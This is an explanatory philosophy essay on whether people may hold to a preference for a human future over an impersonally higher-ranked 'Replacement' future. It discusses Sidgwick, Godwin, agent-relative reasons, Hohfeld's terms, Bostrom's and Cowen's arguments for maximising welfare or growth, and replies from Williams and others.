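# May people hold to their own preferences about the future against impersonal maximising?

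## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers disagree about how far people's own attachments should shape what happens, including the whole of the future. Writers in one tradition use an impersonal ranking, an ordering of outcomes from better to worse that does not depend on who is doing the ranking, and conclude that the highest-ranked possible future should come about. Some of them rank by total welfare, the sum of how well all lives go. Others rank by economic growth, or hold that whatever competition selects ought to prevail.

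Many people want a future that includes their descendants, their language, or simply human beings. That future might not come first on any such list. The question is whether they may hold to that preference, and how far they may act on it, when they know another future ranks higher.

### Continuation and Replacement

Suppose that only two futures are possible. In Continuation, the 10 billion people alive today live out their lives. Growth is slow, and their descendants live 10<sup>12</sup> lives (a trillion). In Replacement, the human line ends, and successors of some other kind live 10<sup>15</sup> lives, a thousand times as many. Those lives are exactly as good as human ones.

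Replacement can be peaceful, where everyone now alive lives out a normal life, or forced, where each of them loses half a life. If a whole life counts as one unit of welfare, the totals are as follows.

| Future | People alive today | Later lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.01 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Replacement, peaceful | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.00001 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
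| Replacement, forced | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.000005 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

Replacement comes out ahead on total welfare by a factor of about 990. The choice of version makes almost no difference, because the 5 billion units that the living lose in the forced version are about one part in 200,000 of the total.

The case is artificially simple. The numbers are given, and the successors are assumed to have lives that can go well or badly. Those lives are equal in quality to people's, so no one can argue that the successors would be happier or wiser. This leaves a very large difference in numbers to weigh against whatever people have in mind when they say they would still prefer Continuation.

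### The impartial ideal

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the ideal behind impersonal ranking in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). He put forward two principles that he found evident on reflection. The first is that one individual's good matters no more than any other's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as their efforts can reach it, and not merely at some part of it. From these he drew a maxim of benevolence, under which each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or secure.

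The two principles do not settle what good consists in. Sidgwick thought that happiness was the only ultimate good, but he argued for that separately, and someone who put knowledge or beauty in its place could take the same point of view. The principles also do not require people to spread their attention evenly. Sidgwick thought that in practice, even when the aim is universal good, each person ought chiefly to look after a limited number of others, generally those closest to them. Closeness matters here only because of what it allows people to achieve.

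A person can accept the first principle and hesitate over the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised 2026) quotes the American philosopher Thomas Nagel doing this. Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe. He then asks whether that standpoint should dominate when people decide what to do, or whether the fact that each person has their own life to live is just as basic to human rationality. The first principle concerns how good each of the two futures is, and the second concerns what anyone has to do about it. A person could therefore agree that Replacement contains far more good and still be undecided about what anyone has to do.

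"Impartial" also needs defining, because people use it to mean "impersonal" or even "moral". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which a person is impartial only with regard to some group and in some respect. Which members of the group gain or lose has no influence on what the person does in that respect. A professor on a hiring committee may be impartial among the job candidates, and impartial among her own five children in the care she gives them, while caring for her children far more than for other people's. Similarly, someone who compares Continuation with Replacement by weighing the interests of all living human beings equally, and giving the successors no weight, is impartial with regard to humanity but partial with regard to the larger group that includes the successors.

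William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, gave a notorious illustration of the ideal in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) retells it. A room is on fire, and a rescuer can save only one of the two people inside. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a book Godwin thought would be of immense benefit to its readers. The other is a chambermaid, who is the rescuer's mother. Godwin concluded that the rescuer must save Fénelon. He answered the objection that the woman is *my* mother by asking "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn the verdict of impartial truth. He applied the same standard to the chambermaid, who he thought ought to choose to die rather than let Fénelon die.

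Godwin had two grounds for preferring Fénelon. The first was that Fénelon was a being of greater worth, with higher faculties. This has no counterpart in Replacement, where the successors' lives are only as good as human lives. The second was that the book would improve thousands of people. This is closer to the case for Replacement, which also depends on numbers, but Godwin was thinking of benefits to readers, whereas most of what Replacement adds is the existence of the successors themselves. Godwin also shows how much room the ideal leaves for different accounts of the good. He reasoned about the fire in terms of consequences, but he tied utility so closely to the growth of truth and wisdom that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his position looks more like perfectionism, which makes the development of human capacities the aim, than like utilitarianism.

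### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Later philosophers used the pronoun that Godwin dismissed to distinguish two kinds of reason. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has. An agent-relative reason is one that a person has because of their own relation to something, such as their child or their project. Nagel first drew the distinction, calling the two kinds "objective" and "subjective", and the British philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the names now in use.

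The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) explains the difference with a phone call. Suppose that I have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. There are two general principles that this reason might fall under:

- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

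Under the first principle, it doesn't matter that she is my friend, because I would have just as much reason to call a stranger if the call made the stranger equally happy. The condition after "if" doesn't mention *p*, so the reason is agent-neutral. Under the second principle the condition does mention *p*, which makes the reason agent-relative. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's grammatical version of the test, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as in "It would help *his* children" or "*he* promised".

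Nagel illustrated the two kinds with a headache and a piano. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan reports in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Nagel holds that if he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, which may be just as strong as his reason to want the headache gone, but other people have very little reason, if any, to care whether he succeeds. Nagel's rough explanation is that nobody chooses to mind a headache, and it is bad whatever the sufferer's values are, while the ambition to play well matters only from the point of view of someone who has adopted it.

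One project can give rise to both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Anyone has reason to want pain to stop, so other people have some reason to spare the would-be pianist the pain of failing. Nagel argues that this reason is much weaker than the pianist's own and has a different object, because the pianist's ambition was to play well, not to avoid disappointment. Kagan uses the distinction to describe consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has better consequences. On this description, a consequentialist thinks that all reasons for action are agent-neutral.

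Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish, as the examples of the friend and the promise show. They are also not private, because anyone can understand why the pianist practises, and anyone else with the same ambition has the same kind of reason.

People can prefer Continuation for agent-relative or agent-neutral reasons. "They would be our descendants" is agent-relative. If it gives people a reason to want Continuation, a successor would have a reason of the same form to want Replacement. "Humanity is a remarkable thing, and the universe would be poorer without it" is agent-neutral if it is a reason at all, and a successor who could understand it would also have that reason to want Continuation. Someone who gives the second reason may disagree with the maximiser about how the two futures rank, while someone who gives only the first can accept the maximiser's ranking and still want the lower-ranked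 future.

### Preference, welfare and value

A person prefers one outcome to another when they favour it and would choose it, other things being equal, if the choice were theirs. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. People often prefer outcomes that would not improve their own welfare. A would-be pianist may prefer ten years of scales to an easier and happier life, and people regularly have preferences about what will happen after they die.

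Peaceful Replacement separates them completely. The people alive today have 10<sup>10</sup> units of welfare in that future, exactly as many as in Continuation, so none of them can complain of a worse life. Many of them might hate the prospect all the same. (Some philosophers count getting what one wants as part of welfare. The unit used here leaves that out: a whole life scores one, whatever its owner wanted to happen afterwards.)

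Value is what makes an outcome or a thing good, whether or not anybody wants it. On one account, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, so the table above also gives the value of each future. On other accounts, a species, a practice or a work of art may have value beyond anything it does for anybody. Nagel was unsure whether such values exist. Economic growth is an increase in output and belongs under none of these headings. People who rank futures by it still have to say whether they want it for the welfare it brings or for something else.

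### Three senses of "entitled"

People who say they are entitled to prefer Continuation could mean at least three things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) defined terms for two of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out his definitions.

The first is a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege. A person has a liberty to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. Someone who finds a shell on a beach, for example, is at liberty to pick it up. Being entitled to a preference in this sense can mean that it isn't wrong to have the preference or that it isn't wrong to act on it. The two can differ, since a juror may hope that the defendant goes free but still have a duty to vote on the evidence.

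The second term is "claim". One person has a claim that another do something, or refrain from it, if and only if the other owes them a duty to do so. The most important claim here is to non-interference, which is what writers on the subject usually mean by a negative right.

The third sense is standing. A preference has standing when those who decide a shared outcome have to count it. One could call standing a further kind of claim against them, but it differs in that they only have to give the preference some weight and may then decide against it.

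Each of these can hold without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a liberty alone with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where everyone may do anything in self-defence and no one has a claim against attack. In a milder case, two people reach for the same shell. Each may take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. Nobody is deciding for both of them, so the question of standing does not come up.

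A person can also have a claim without a liberty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that someone who says "I have a right to do it" is telling other people not to interfere, not denying that the act would be wrong. Godwin came close to describing such a case. He thought that a man with ten pounds to spare does wrong if he keeps them from a neighbour in need, unless the money could do more good elsewhere. Yet he did not think that the neighbour could simply take the money. The man has no liberty to keep it, but he has something very like a claim against anyone who would take it. His wish to keep it has no standing, because Godwin gave no weight to caprice in deciding where money should go.

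Under consequentialism as Kagan defines it, the agent's own well-being counts in the total along with everyone else's, but the agent may never favour it at the expense of the greater good. If the total also includes satisfied preferences, everyone's preferences count, but no one may act on their own when another act would produce a greater total. Nor does anyone have a basic claim against interference that would bring about a better result.

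Liberty and claim can also occur together without standing. A chess player is at liberty to try to win and has a claim that his opponent not distract him, but an arbiter ruling on a disputed move should give no weight to how much the player wants to win.

If someone alive today who prefers Continuation has only a liberty, she does no wrong in working for it or in refusing to help the successors, but other people may be just as free to work for Replacement, and she has no complaint if they succeed. If she has a claim, there are things nobody may do to her to bring about Replacement, and taking half her life is the obvious candidate. It is harder to say what a claim would rule out in the peaceful version, where she lives as long and as well as she would have anyway. If her preference has standing, whoever decides which future comes about has to weigh it even in the peaceful version, although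 other people's preferences, or the 10<sup>15</sup> lives, may still outweigh it.

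## Arguments for maximising growth or total welfare

The figures for Continuation and Replacement are invented. Two well-known arguments are meant to show that people face real choices on that scale, and that small changes now can add or remove vast amounts of good later. One ranks futures by the welfare of everyone who lives in them, the other by economic growth. Unlike the view that whatever survives natural selection ought to prevail, both rank futures by how much of something good they contain.

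### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that an advanced civilisation could use the energy stars radiate into empty space to sustain lives worth living, so every year that nobody does so is a loss of potential lives. He estimated that loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.

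His larger estimate assumes that computers could run minds like ours. The energy of one star could drive about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. That makes 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star and 10<sup>38</sup> in the supercluster. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay forgoes 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second of delay forgoes roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives.

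The smaller estimate is for people who doubt that a computer could have a mind. If 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> of them, and each second of delay prevents more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives. That is ten times the number of all the later lives in Continuation.

To get from these figures to a conclusion about what to do, the argument needs four premises:

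1. A civilisation that spread through space could support populations of this size.
2. The people in them would have lives worth living.
3. An outcome is better the more such lives it contains, however many there are already and whenever they take place.
4. People ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up.

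The third premise follows from ranking outcomes by total welfare, which philosophers call the total view. Bostrom pointed out that weaker premises would also be enough. Someone could value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, or discount the future slightly, and still find the loss enormous. But the argument does require counting it as a loss when possible people never exist, and many philosophers reject that idea.

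The fourth premise is close to Sidgwick's principle that a rational being ought to aim at good generally. Someone who accepts the first three premises but not the fourth has agreed only to a ranking. Bostrom didn't defend the fourth premise. He addressed his conclusion to utilitarians and said that views with non-utilitarian elements might or might not support it.

### Why safety comes before speed

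Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, although they seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. He reasoned that a civilisation may never spread at all, which would be a far greater loss than spreading late. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the date of expansion by years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, one percentage point of extra probability that it happens is worth 10 million years of delay.

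That conclusion has since changed how people use Bostrom's title. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use it to mean the loss if expansion fails or goes wrong, while his paper was about the loss from delaying expansion.

The argument is more compatible than it looks with wanting a slower life, but less compatible with wanting a smaller future. By this reckoning, a community that delays technology for fifty years does very little harm if the delay makes survival even slightly more likely. Continuation is much worse because it forgoes 99.9% of possible lives, so it might itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Replacement would not, provided the successors originated on Earth.

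### Cowen's argument for growth

The American economist Tyler Cowen published *Stubborn Attachments* in 2018 and summarised it the following January in an online symposium, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Life in a much wealthier society is better for almost everyone.
2. Small differences in growth rates, kept up for long enough, make one society much wealthier than another.
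3. A gain in well-being doesn't matter less because it comes later.
4. So a society should do what maximises sustainable growth, within the limits of human rights.

By wealth he means what he calls Wealth Plus. This starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, and adjusts it for leisure, environmental sustainability and social goods that the official figures may leave out. He supports the claim about wealthier societies with comparisons few people would dispute. For example, it is better to live in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and better to live in Denmark today than in 1930.

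For the power of compounding, Cowen uses the history of the United States. If the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. The same arithmetic over other periods looks like this:

| Years of growth | Output at 1% a year | Output at 2% a year | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 times today's | 2.7 times today's | 1.6 |
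| 100 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 2.7 |
| 200 | 7.3 times | 52 times | 7.2 |
| 500 | 145 times | 20,000 times | 138 |

Because growth compounds, a preference that lowers annual growth by one percentage point leaves people two centuries from now with one-seventh of what they would have had. If a preference lowers output once without slowing growth, the loss does not compound. For example, if people leave a forest standing and output is 1% lower from then on, it will still be 1% lower in 200 years.

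Cowen accepts that a firm should value next year's cash above cash in thirty years, but he objects to discounting well-being in the same way. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today would outweigh about 39 billion lives 500 years from now. In a 2018 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, he added the example of astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and age very little before returning to Earth in the distant future. Anyone who discounts well-being by date would have to care less about the crew's safety because their ship was faster.

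Cowen thinks that rights limit the pursuit of growth, so some acts, such as torturing and killing babies, are wrong even if they would raise long-term growth. He admits that he says little about which rights people have, and calls the idea a placeholder. Such rights would presumably rule out forced Replacement, but it is hard to see which of them peaceful Replacement would violate. Cowen's case for growth also doesn't clearly favour Replacement, because he describes the benefits of growth as benefits to human beings. He considers it a weakness of his book that it offers little guidance when human interests conflict with those of animals, and he would have the same difficulty with successors.

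### Whether compounding settles whose preferences win

Almost any policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the two groups against each other. Cowen argues that growth avoids this problem because, after a few generations, people in the faster-growing society are so much better off that nobody needs to decide whose wishes deserved more weight at the start. His rule for such disagreements, the "principle of growth" given in one reader's *Book notes*, is that a society should make the political choices that maximise sustainable growth in Wealth Plus. He compares a growing economy to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that grows forever. According to *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the plant's yield eventually becomes so large that small differences of taste between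 one plant and another stop mattering.

Maximising growth works as a goal only if people agree on what is growing. The Cato Institute's review *Stubborn Attachments* objects that they don't, and cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under realistic conditions, no procedure can turn everyone's preferences into a consistent ranking for society without imposing somebody's. Cowen needs everyone to accept one definition of Wealth Plus, and there is no reason to expect that. Saverocity's *Book review* adds that if two people give different weights to the environment, compounding drives their estimates further apart.

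Growth can greatly enlarge a disagreement about how to weigh output against wild land. Suppose that output grows by 2% a year while wild land shrinks by 1% a year. Ann and Ben each combine the two quantities into an index by raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Ann gives output a weight of 0.9 and land 0.1, while Ben gives output 0.2 and land 0.8. After 200 years, Ann's index has risen 29-fold and Ben's has fallen by more than half.

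In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen replied that a richer society can have more of whatever else people value. This is a good answer for books, travel, medicine and parks, but a poor one for things that more money can't bring back, such as a living language or human descendants. After a language's last native speaker has died, a rich country can pay for dictionaries and recordings, but the people who wanted their grandchildren to grow up speaking it haven't got what they wanted.

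Cowen himself has preferences about what the future should contain. When Wiblin asked about drugs that would make life many times more pleasant without harming anyone, Cowen said that he wouldn't want the whole world to become lotus eaters. This is consistent with his view that truth, beauty and justice matter as well as pleasure, but he didn't derive the preference from the growth rate.

### Growth and well-being

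A dissenter can also deny that more growth means better lives. Cowen points out that richer people within a country are clearly happier than poorer people. Comparisons between countries are less clear because people in some poor countries report being quite happy, but he thinks they use the words differently. In one poll, for example, Kenyans were fairly satisfied with their health care, which he attributes to lower expectations. He adds that surveys leave out people who have already died because of poverty. Wiblin, though sympathetic to the argument, thought it an open question how much wealth adds to happiness today.

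Even if more wealth always improves well-being, it may do so by less and less. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and that population stays constant. Over two centuries, income doubles 5.7 times at 2% growth and 2.9 times at 1%. The faster-growing society ends up about seven times as rich as the other, but its people's well-being has risen only about twice as much. Cowen partly concedes this. He wrote in the Cato Unbound symposium that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth, and that the reasons become compelling for someone who also values creativity, discovery and tolerance. His case therefore depends heavily on values that other people may not share.

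### Early losers and later winners

Growth policies can leave some people worse off now for the sake of people who don't yet exist. Current Affairs' *Stubborn Detachment* (2019), a hostile review, quotes Cowen as saying that our strongest obligations are to growth and the spread of civilisation "rather than to engage in massive charitable redistribution". At the Cato Unbound symposium, Joshua Kim, a sociologist, asked why he should give up spending on community colleges, or a higher minimum wage, to enrich grandchildren who will be far richer than he is anyway. His point is stronger given the table's figures. At 1% growth, people 200 years from now will have seven times as much as people today, and the maximiser asks today's poor to give something up so that those people can have 52 times as much instead of seven.

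Cowen answers that the conflict is smaller than Kim supposes. Programmes against malnutrition and sensible spending on education both raise growth, and he expects growth to do more for the poor than redistribution would. He also thinks that working hard, saving and looking after one's family serve growth better than extreme sacrifice. These empirical claims may well be right in many cases, but they don't help someone who really does lose. Compensation ordinarily goes to the person who bore the loss, but here it goes to strangers born after that person has died. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen accepted that growth policies even change which people are born. He said he was judging the total good, not particular individuals, and that this made his argument "a little oddly collectivist".

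The philosopher Agnes Callard raised the same worry at the Cato Unbound symposium. Cowen's book suggests that societies should spend less on keeping old people alive, partly because a new life makes up for some of the value of a lost one. By the same reasoning, nobody should pay a million dollars to repair a house that would cost half a million to rebuild. Callard replied that a person can't be replaced the way a house can. Even if it is good that a child is born after someone dies, the child isn't a substitute for the person who died.

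Cowen replied that if lives can't be compared, nobody can rank social outcomes, and if they can, compounding growth will decide the ranking. Callard rejected this dilemma. She reads her students' one-page outlines but declines to read their drafts, and she sets that limit by asking what she owes each student, without working out whose mind is worth more. She has shown that people can limit what they give without measuring anyone's worth. It is less clear whether a finance minister could divide a fixed budget between hospitals and research in the same way.

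### Physical limits

Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. He expects growth to slow, to accelerate until it reaches some limit, or to end in collapse.

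The obvious reply is that an economy can become more valuable without using more material. Karnofsky considers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world's output for a year, and then that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that value in about 9,000 years. He allows that such an economy is conceivable, but sees no reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last for a hundred centuries.

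In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that readers have told him they will worry about the limit on growth in a few thousand years. Cowen can say much the same, since a limit 8,200 years away does not change the figures for the year 2200. His best guess is that civilisation will last for centuries, not tens of thousands of years, and he says that his arguments apply best to outcomes on something like the present path.

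A limit on output changes how much slow growth matters in a long future. Suppose that output can never exceed a million times its present level. An economy growing at 2% a year reaches that limit in about 700 years, and one growing at 1% in about 1,390. After that they are equally rich, so the slower economy has lost only the 690 years or so of delay. That is a disaster if civilisation lasts for 1,000 years, but less than a millionth of the whole if it lasts for a billion. Cowen's argument is therefore strongest if the future is fairly short, while Bostrom's reasons for putting safety first outweigh it if the future is very long.

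### Ord on advancing progress

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord found a further gap in the case for growth. If a burst of progress puts civilisation permanently one year ahead of where it would have been, each later year seems better than it would have been, since life is generally improving. But humanity will end at some point, and the value of the extra progress depends on whether the end comes a year earlier too.

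Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the mathematics. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the value of a year at present, *v*<sub>τ</sub> the value of a year at the very end, and *δt* the time gained, in years. If the end date is fixed, because the sun burns out, say, then humanity skips a stretch of time at today's level and gains a stretch of the same length at the final level:

change in value ≈ (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × *δt*

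If the end moves forward as well, because people eventually discover some weapon that destroys them, humanity skips the stretch at today's level and gets nothing in return:

change in value ≈ −*v*<sub>0</sub> × *δt*

Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener gets to the best songs sooner and hears one song fewer. Neither formula contains the length of the future, so a year's advance isn't more valuable just because civilisation lasts a billion years rather than a million.

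If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress by a year gains nine present years' worth of value if the end date is fixed and loses one if it isn't. The advance is therefore worth having on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the date is fixed. Ord considers this a promising way to defend the case for progress, and says he hasn't shown progress to be bad. Another possible defence is that moving ahead a year might skip that year's share of the risk. He is less hopeful that technology will provide a defence by saving people from asteroids and volcanoes, because the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century, and progress seems to have created larger risks of its own.

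Cowen answers such worries by arguing that growth and stability usually go together. A poor society can't defend itself or pay for the science that might deflect an asteroid, and better institutions help with both. Where growth and stability conflict, he doesn't simply maximise. Eli Dourado, another participant in the Cato Unbound symposium, asked about a gamble that was equally likely to triple the world's wealth or destroy civilisation, for an expected gain of 50%. Cowen replied that he puts special weight on extinction and would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49.

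Ord notes that the argument can be adapted for someone who cares about one country or culture. The question is then whether progress hastens the end of that group. This matters for anyone who prefers Continuation, because growth that brings the successors sooner could add to total welfare and still shorten the human future.

### Growth that people already want

Growth often serves people's preferences. People want medicine, enough to eat and children who survive, and growth has done a great deal to provide them. They also tend to migrate to richer countries, as Cowen says. Living people may have stronger reasons to hurry than an impersonal utilitarian has. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case, so the 10<sup>29</sup> lives do not count. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would deprive each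 living person of about 40 years of life. But if there were a 1% chance of living for a billion years in an advanced civilisation, that chance would be worth 10 million years to each of them, and they would have to reach that civilisation before they died of old age. A utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to balance safety against speed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models when existing people should want AI far more capable than themselves, and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the essay *Full speed ahead*, some settings of his model favour launching immediately when the chance of disaster is 95%.

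Those results depend on the model counting quality-adjusted years of life. The patient in the surgery comparison, however, would normally have a say in whether to operate. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want other things too, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he was examining one stance without endorsing it overall.

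Someone who wants both a longer life and human descendants may find that the technology that could extend their life also puts their hope of human descendants at risk. Peaceful Replacement, as defined here, does not extend the lives of people alive today, so it removes their usual reason for welcoming growth. If it came with a cure for ageing, many of them might choose it for their own benefit.

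## Whether a preference can be mistaken

Bostrom and Cowen address people who already care about welfare or wealth. Someone who prefers Continuation may accept every figure in the table and still not care that Replacement has the higher total. She is mistaken only if the ranking by total has authority even over people who don't care about it. Philosophers disagree about what could give it that authority.

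### Sidgwick and the egoist

Sidgwick thought the demand for impersonal maximising came from reason itself. He looked for principles so abstract that anyone who understood them would see they were true. Ordinary moral rules failed this test. The duty to keep promises, for example, seemed to him to need further justification. But the duty not to put one's own smaller good above someone else's greater good seemed to him as evident as a mathematical axiom.

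Sidgwick began with equity. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. Something in their natures or circumstances has to justify the difference. Sidgwick admitted that this does little more than put the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in ways they would complain about if treated the same. A rule that everyone may favour their own children easily satisfies this principle. So does a preference for Continuation, if the person who holds it would allow a successor to prefer Replacement on the same terms.

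On prudence, Sidgwick held that a person's good on the whole is made up of what is good at each moment of their life, and that the mere date of a moment is no reason to care more or less about it. He built up universal good in the same way, by adding together the goods of all human or sentient beings, and derived his maxim of benevolence from it.

The weak point in the argument is the step from one life to all lives. A person who gives up a pleasure on Tuesday for a greater one on Thursday will be there to enjoy it, but nobody experiences the total across all lives. Sidgwick knew that an egoist could refuse this step. If the egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, Sidgwick conceded, there seems to be "no opening" for an argument that would persuade him. Sidgwick had an answer only if the egoist also claimed that his happiness was good from the point of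 view of the universe, because an equal amount of happiness in someone else would then be just as good. Sidgwick wrote that he too found it difficult not to admit the "authority" of self-love.

*Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025) defines Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". Francesco Orsi explains in *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) that when the two conflict, neither gives the stronger reason. Sidgwick thought that only a just God could prevent the conflict. Scholars dispute what kind of conflict it is. In *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason* (1988), Brink finds two readings in the text and thinks Sidgwick's considered view was that utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism the correct theory of individual rationality. On that reading, someone who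 ignores the greater good may act wrongly without being irrational.

An egoist has no reason to mind Peaceful Replacement, though, because it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone now alive. Anyone who prefers Continuation therefore needs a broader version of the argument. The philosopher Alison Hills offers one, arguing that the dualism isn't confined to egoism and utilitarianism and that nobody can show any moral theory to be rationally required. Someone who says "my aim is that human beings continue", without claiming that this aim is justified from the point of view of the universe, seems as hard to refute as the egoist. But Sidgwick thought that self-love had some authority of its own, and he never said the same of attachment to a species. Being hard to refute is also fairly weak support for an aim, since absurd aims can be hard to refute too.

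### Reasons that start from what a person cares about

The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further than Sidgwick and argued that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, but Williams denied that he has any reason to, because his desire depends on a false belief.

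On this account, a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the motivation to do it by sound deliberation from their existing motives. Williams called all of these motives together a person's "subjective motivational set", and included loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires. He understood deliberation broadly, to include finding the means to an end, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and imagining clearly what an outcome would be like. He called reasons that a person can reach in this way internal, as distinct from external reasons, which would apply to a person whether or not they could reach them.

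Williams took his example of a supposed external reason from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose that no amount of clear thinking, starting from what he cares about, would lead him to enlist. Williams asked what his family could then mean by saying that he has a reason to. If it is a reason, Owen must be able to act on it, so it must be possible for correct reasoning to lead him to be moved by it. But he has no motive from which that reasoning could start. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, confused, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that the family would be pleased.

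A maximiser who tells an indifferent person that she has reason to want Replacement is in much the same position as Owen's family. Her preference can still be criticised. Suppose she wants Continuation because she wants people to go on speaking her language, then learns that no language is likely to survive a trillion lives in recognisable form. Her preference depended on a factual mistake, as the gin drinker's did. She could also find that she cares more about there being happy lives than about whose lives they are. Williams allowed for both kinds of correction, and both begin with something she cares about.

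Williams also denied that wanting something commits a person to thinking it good. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he called thinking it good "an extra step", because to call a thing good is to suggest that other people could recognise it as good. Orsi examines several replies in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, including the reply that the desired thing only has to seem good, and finds that none works. If Williams is right, a person can prefer Continuation without asserting anything about its value, so she can't have asserted anything false.

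Williams thought people could stand back from their attachments. According to Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Williams dismissed Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" as a fiction but kept an "outside" perspective. Smyth suggests this is best understood as imagining someone who lacks an attachment and trying to justify it to them. Whoever does this keeps most of their other values. But the imagined person won't be moved by the attachment itself, so the justification has to appeal to something else, and the danger is that the person who offers it may come to hold the attachment only on those terms. For example, someone who learns to defend human survival solely by its good consequences will have no defence left when Replacement has better ones.

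### Yudkowsky on human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, agrees that there is no authority outside human minds to correct human values, but he is much more willing than Williams to call things right and wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or found a lover, but not care whether it had done either.

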